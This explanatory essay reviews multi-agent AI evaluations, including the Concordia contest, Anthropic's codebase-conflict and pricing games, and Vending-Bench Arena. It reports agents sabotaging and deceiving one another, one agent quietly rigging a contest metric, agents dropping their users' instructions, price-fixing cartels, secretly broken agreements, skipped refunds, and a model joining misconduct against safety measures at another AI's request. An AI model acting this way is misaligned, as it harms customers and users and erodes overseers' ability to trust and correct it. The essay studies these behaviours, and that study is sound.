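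Concordia is software that works much like a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent plays a character with a life history, reads what the character can see, and writes what the character tries to do. A language model acting as game master decides what happens and tells the players. The contest had five substrates:

- **Pub Coordination:** friends choose pubs, and each has favourites but also wants company. A pub may turn out to be closed.
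- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- **State Formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers choose between striking and working. If enough of them strike, wages rise for all, but a worker who stays on the job gets paid in the meantime.
- **Reality Show:** contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

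Entrants submitted only the code around the model, which could store memories, do calculations and query the model before each move. Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, with a limit on how often the code could call it. The winning entry had the model look for common ground among the other agents while still considering its own profit. Another entry gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the lowest expected loss.

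For two months, entrants could try their agents on public scenarios and see a score. The organisers then ran the final entries on 14 hidden scenarios, with new settings and new co-players, in both resident and visitor modes. They ranked the entries by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and the top five played with each other in a last round.

Smith and colleagues define an agent's score in a given scenario based on the proportion of players who end up in jointly cooperative strategies. In the contest, a language model scored the outcomes that the game master described, and the ranking used each agent's individual returns. These returns measure cooperation in scenarios where an agent does well if, and only if, it finds and takes the opportunities for mutual gain. The organisers relaxed this condition in some hidden scenarios by adding uncooperative co-players, to test whether agents could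 adapt when there was nothing to gain from cooperating.

Of 197 participants, 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible score in each scenario to 1 for the highest. The average approached 0.9 in one scenario and passed 0.5 in several, but was below 0.5 in most. Only five entries did significantly better than the baseline, called the rational agent. Several entrants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which Smith and colleagues say may be a sign of overfitting. If they are right, a contest without hidden scenarios would have overstated how well these agents cooperate.

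Smith and colleagues report that agents had moderate success in negotiation but serious difficulty when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. They labelled each substrate in advance with the abilities it should require. They estimate that having to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points in each case.

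This is weak evidence about any one ability. Four of the five substrates, all except Haggling, carry the persuasion label, so the persuasion result may partly reflect that Haggling was easier. Only Pub Coordination carries the coordination label. Negotiation is also among the labels that lowered scores, which seems inconsistent with the moderate success reported there.

### What the ranking measures

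The organisers decided which strategies count as cooperative. In the labour substrate, a successful strike counts as cooperation even though it leaves the boss worse off. Sellers who held out together for a higher price would be doing something similar, and Hammond and colleagues would call that collusion. Smith and colleagues defend relying on prior knowledge of what cooperation looks like because it means they don't have to compare one party's welfare with another's. That is a reasonable way to run a contest, but someone with another definition of cooperation might rank the same behaviour differently.

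The score also mixes capability with disposition. The scenarios mostly reward cooperation, so a selfish agent that notices this can do as well as a generous one. An entry's disposition also comes partly from its code. One entrant described a strategy of manipulating opponents' reasoning in a "zero-sum competitive environment", which is nearly the opposite of what the organisers had built. Another wrote code to detect and cooperate with copies of its own agent. That could help in resident mode, where copies are the majority, without making the agent a better partner for strangers.

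To assess the agents on more than their scores, Smith and colleagues had a language model read the logs and rate each agent on traits such as fairness and empathy. Higher ratings correlated with higher returns. But in one haggling log, a merchant says it paid two coins for each apple, offers to sell at one and a half, and then comes down to one and a quarter. The language model's summary praises the merchant's assertiveness, flexibility and cooperative intent, even though the merchant was, by its own account, selling at a loss.

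Elo ratings depend on who else entered. An entry called MegaMind led the first stage with 1588, and the eventual winner was fourth with 1564. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 24 points gives an expected result of 1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)), or about 0.53, barely better than even. In the last round, among the five finalists and the baseline, MegaMind came last with 1433, behind the baseline's 1459. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is sensitive to noise, and they recalculated the rankings with other voting methods. In their tables, the entry in third place by Elo was sixth by one method and tied for first by another, which contradicts their statement that the same three agents came out on top each time. Every method they tried on the last round gave the same winner.

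Finally, results for added code may not carry over to a newer model. Smith and colleagues used a single model, Gemma, so that richer teams could not buy an advantage, and they list this choice among the study's limitations. They attribute many of the failures to Gemma, which lost track of goals or got distracted. Entrants also complained that their agents said one thing and did another. Code that compensates for such lapses may add little to a model that rarely has them. The organisers have released the entries' code, so other researchers could test whether the ranking changes with a current model.

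## Long-running simulations and how far test behaviour can be trusted

The agents in the Concordia Contest ran on a small model and played fictional characters. Newer tests give much stronger models tasks closer to a real job, such as programming for hours or running a business for a simulated year.

### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based one test in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) on behaviour it had seen in real use. The researchers asked three copies of a model to translate the same server software, each into a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. Each run lasted four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

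Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic classified each run's ending as force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), truce (all agreed on a resolution) or unresolved. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were unresolved. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

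The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it counts only how runs ended. In some of those runs, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

A truce can also be a bad outcome. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the best-performing version of the software would win. One agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losers conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but the agents had decided a question that their users should have decided.

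### Pricing and pooled facts

Agents can also do harm when they stop competing, for example if they run shops. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. The game follows the Bertrand model, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller and sellers with equal prices split the market.

Suppose n sellers hold a high price and together earn a profit of 1 per round, or 1/n each. A seller that undercuts the rest by a penny takes almost all of that profit for one round, but earns nothing afterwards if the others then drop to the wholesale price for good. Let w again be the weight a seller puts on the next round. Keeping the high price is worth (1/n)/(1 − w) and undercutting is worth about 1, so the high price lasts if w ≥ 1 − 1/n. The minimum w is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, which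 is why economists expect collusion to be harder in larger groups.

When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone do not prove it, because competing sellers with equal costs would also end up charging the same wholesale price. The evidence for collusion has to be a shared price that stays above cost.

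The sellers may also have matched because they were near-copies. In a separate experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Similarity can therefore lead to collusion in one game and mutual defection in another.

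In another experiment, the agents had no conflict of interest. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but facts that individual agents held alone showed that the other was better. Over 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. The other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence. The groups failed because agents kept decisive facts to themselves or gave way to the apparent consensus.

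Making agents more trusting would not solve this, because an agent that readily believes a lone dissenter will do better in the group vote but worse with an informant that lies. Anthropic also gave single agents four informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

### Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers and haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. The Arena version puts several agents at the same location, where they can email and trade with each other. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest product. A run takes about 2,000 turns, according to a slide by co-founder Lukas Petersson,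 published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). The instructions strongly encourage competition. According to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on an earlier Claude system card, they included a threat to shut down agents that underperformed.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) measures price-fixing by who proposes it, how many runs contain a cartel, and how often agents try to coordinate in their emails. In five Arena runs, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 and tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email. It still finished behind both other models.

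Five runs is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Counting runs also treats a brief agreement the same as one that lasts all year.

Fable 5 looks worse here than Mythos 5 did in the codebase test, although the two models are closely related. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains that Anthropic releases each model of this class in two forms with different safeguards. A readiness to make deals with other agents may lead a model to agree truces in a fight over software but form cartels when selling drinks.

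The next model, Claude Opus 5, raised the opposite problem. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it joined pricing agreements and then broke them 11 times across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 left Kimi K3 unaware of one broken agreement for a week. This behaviour would count against Opus 5 in a test of whether agents keep their promises, but it might count in the model's favour in a test for collusion, since customers gain when a cartel breaks down.

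### A link to training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives some evidence on why Claude models behaved this way. Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. The company found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did not lie about refunds or try to control a rival through its supplies, both of which earlier Claude models had done. But it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, and ended the solo test with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Part of that drop is probably due to the highest effort setting, at which Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more often. At a lower setting it made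 $5,787.

Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and frequently threatened a price war against agents that broke an agreement. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, therefore goes too far in saying that the bad behaviours disappeared once Anthropic removed the training.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether training agents to compete makes them more prone to conflict, a question Hammond and colleagues raised. It suggests that such training can have this effect even when its purpose is partly defensive. However, the comparison is not controlled, because successive models differ in many ways. Opus 4.7's training also combined business skills with resistance to exploitation, and to separate their effects, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models on each alone.

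### What a test can prove

Cecilia Elena Tilli doubts that more games will settle how advanced agents behave in the real world. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she argues that simple games are too unlike real settings, while complicated ones make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning. Besides the competence problem that GovSim exposed, she says that framing, familiarity and evaluation awareness can distort the results.

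Framing means that a model responds to the story around a game as well as to its payoffs. It may explain why GPT-4-turbo survived every run in GovSim's fishery but none in its pasture. Neither score alone describes how the model treats shared resources.

Hammond and colleagues call the problem of familiarity "contamination". Outsiders can rarely check for it, because developers such as Anthropic keep their mix of training data private. The effect is easier to measure when a test has right answers that can leak onto the web. In a search test for teams of agents, Anthropic found 11 problems that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Researchers can't make the same correction for the prisoner's dilemma, because they can't remove the game from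 a trained model. They can instead change a game's rules, as Guo and colleagues did with Clean Up.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. According to Anthropic's system card, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish records of real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Recognising a test need not change what a model does. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, its behaviour changed only modestly. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, argues that the card's reassuring conclusions go further than its evidence, partly because of evaluation awareness.

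The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it suspects a test, but in Vending-Bench this awareness seems to make behaviour worse in some cases and better in others. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying refunds because the customers were only part of a simulation. Opus 4.8 turned down one price-fixing deal because it was "probably against the rules", apparently fearing a penalty in the game. A cartel in the Arena may therefore overstate or understate how much the same model would collude in a real market. Petersson replied, according to TechFeed's summary, that nobody has established that models distinguish benchmarks from real operations as reliably as people distinguish video games from life.

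The codebase test is less exposed to these problems than the vending machine tests. Its agents used Claude Code, a real programming product, on working virtual machines, and the conflict resembled one from actual use. But the test used only copies of the same Claude model, and only instructions that could not all be carried out.

### Testing one property at a time

Tilli proposes to break cooperation down into properties and test each separately. Her list has 27, including how much an agent discounts the future, whether it wants to end up ahead of others, whether it keeps commitments at a cost, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would then study how each property changes the outcome of interactions and measure how strongly a given model has it.

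Her example of the second kind is a set of questions by Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2025) on Newcomb-like problems. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take either a closed box alone or that box plus a second one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are fixed and the two together always hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there.

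The same disagreement arises when a model plays the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy. Let q be the probability that the copy makes the same choice. Using the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an evidential reasoner expects:

- 3q from cooperating
- q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from defecting

An evidential reasoner cooperates with its copy when q, the probability that both make the same choice, is above 5/7, or about 71%. A causal reasoner with the same payoffs defects whatever q is. A model's answers to Newcomb-like questions should therefore help to predict how it treats its own copies, and researchers can ask these questions in many wordings without running any games. They can also check whether a way of reasoning becomes more common as models become more capable.

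However, models may not act on what they can explain. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run proposed it. Anthropic reports a similar gap in its own experiments, where every model understood in the abstract that informants may have their own motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but the models often did not act on this unprompted. An evaluator who asks a model questions about a property may therefore measure its knowledge instead of its disposition.

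Tilli concedes that the method depends on choosing and defining the right properties, and that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another. She therefore still wants simulations, but as checks on predictions. For example, if separate tests showed that a model gives the next round less than half the weight of the current one, theory would predict that it will defect against a grim-trigger partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A game could then test this prediction. If the model cooperated anyway, the researchers would know that they had measured the wrong thing or missed another property.

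Another response is to keep the games and record more than the moves. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, and scored actions, stated reasoning and messages separately. The three scores can come apart, as they did in the hardest games, which involve private information or hidden roles:

| Model | Actions | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
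| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

The two models with the best reasoning scores here communicated worst. People were much more consistent across the three measures than the models. Separate scores can also expose an agent that cooperates while planning to exploit its partner, or one that picks an unfair contest for its rivals, as the Rust agent did. But Xie and colleagues used a model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score reasoning, and it was also one of the 11 models they tested.

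### System cards

Developers have put little of this into their system cards. In a review of 26 August 2026, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in them, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. That count is slightly low, because the card for Opus 4.8 has a section of multi-agent tests and the card for Opus 4.6 includes the team search test, in which a team scored 86.57% and the best single agent 83.73%. These tests measure whether several agents can do one job better than one agent can. No agent on such a team gains at another's expense, so the results don't show how agents behave when they have mixed motives. Anderson's count also predates the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September.

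Tests of single models sometimes accidentally reveal problems between agents. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, a non-profit, tested Opus 4.8 in 346 simulated scenarios. In a light review of the results, they found one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour towards safety measures. According to Anthropic, the model had followed another AI system's instructions to take part in the misconduct and had not started it.

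Anderson wrote the review after real incidents in which groups of AI agents coordinated without permission while attacking outside computer systems. He accepts that a test of one agent might have brought out the same misconduct, but argues that such a test could not show how the behaviour would spread through a group or what the group could do together.
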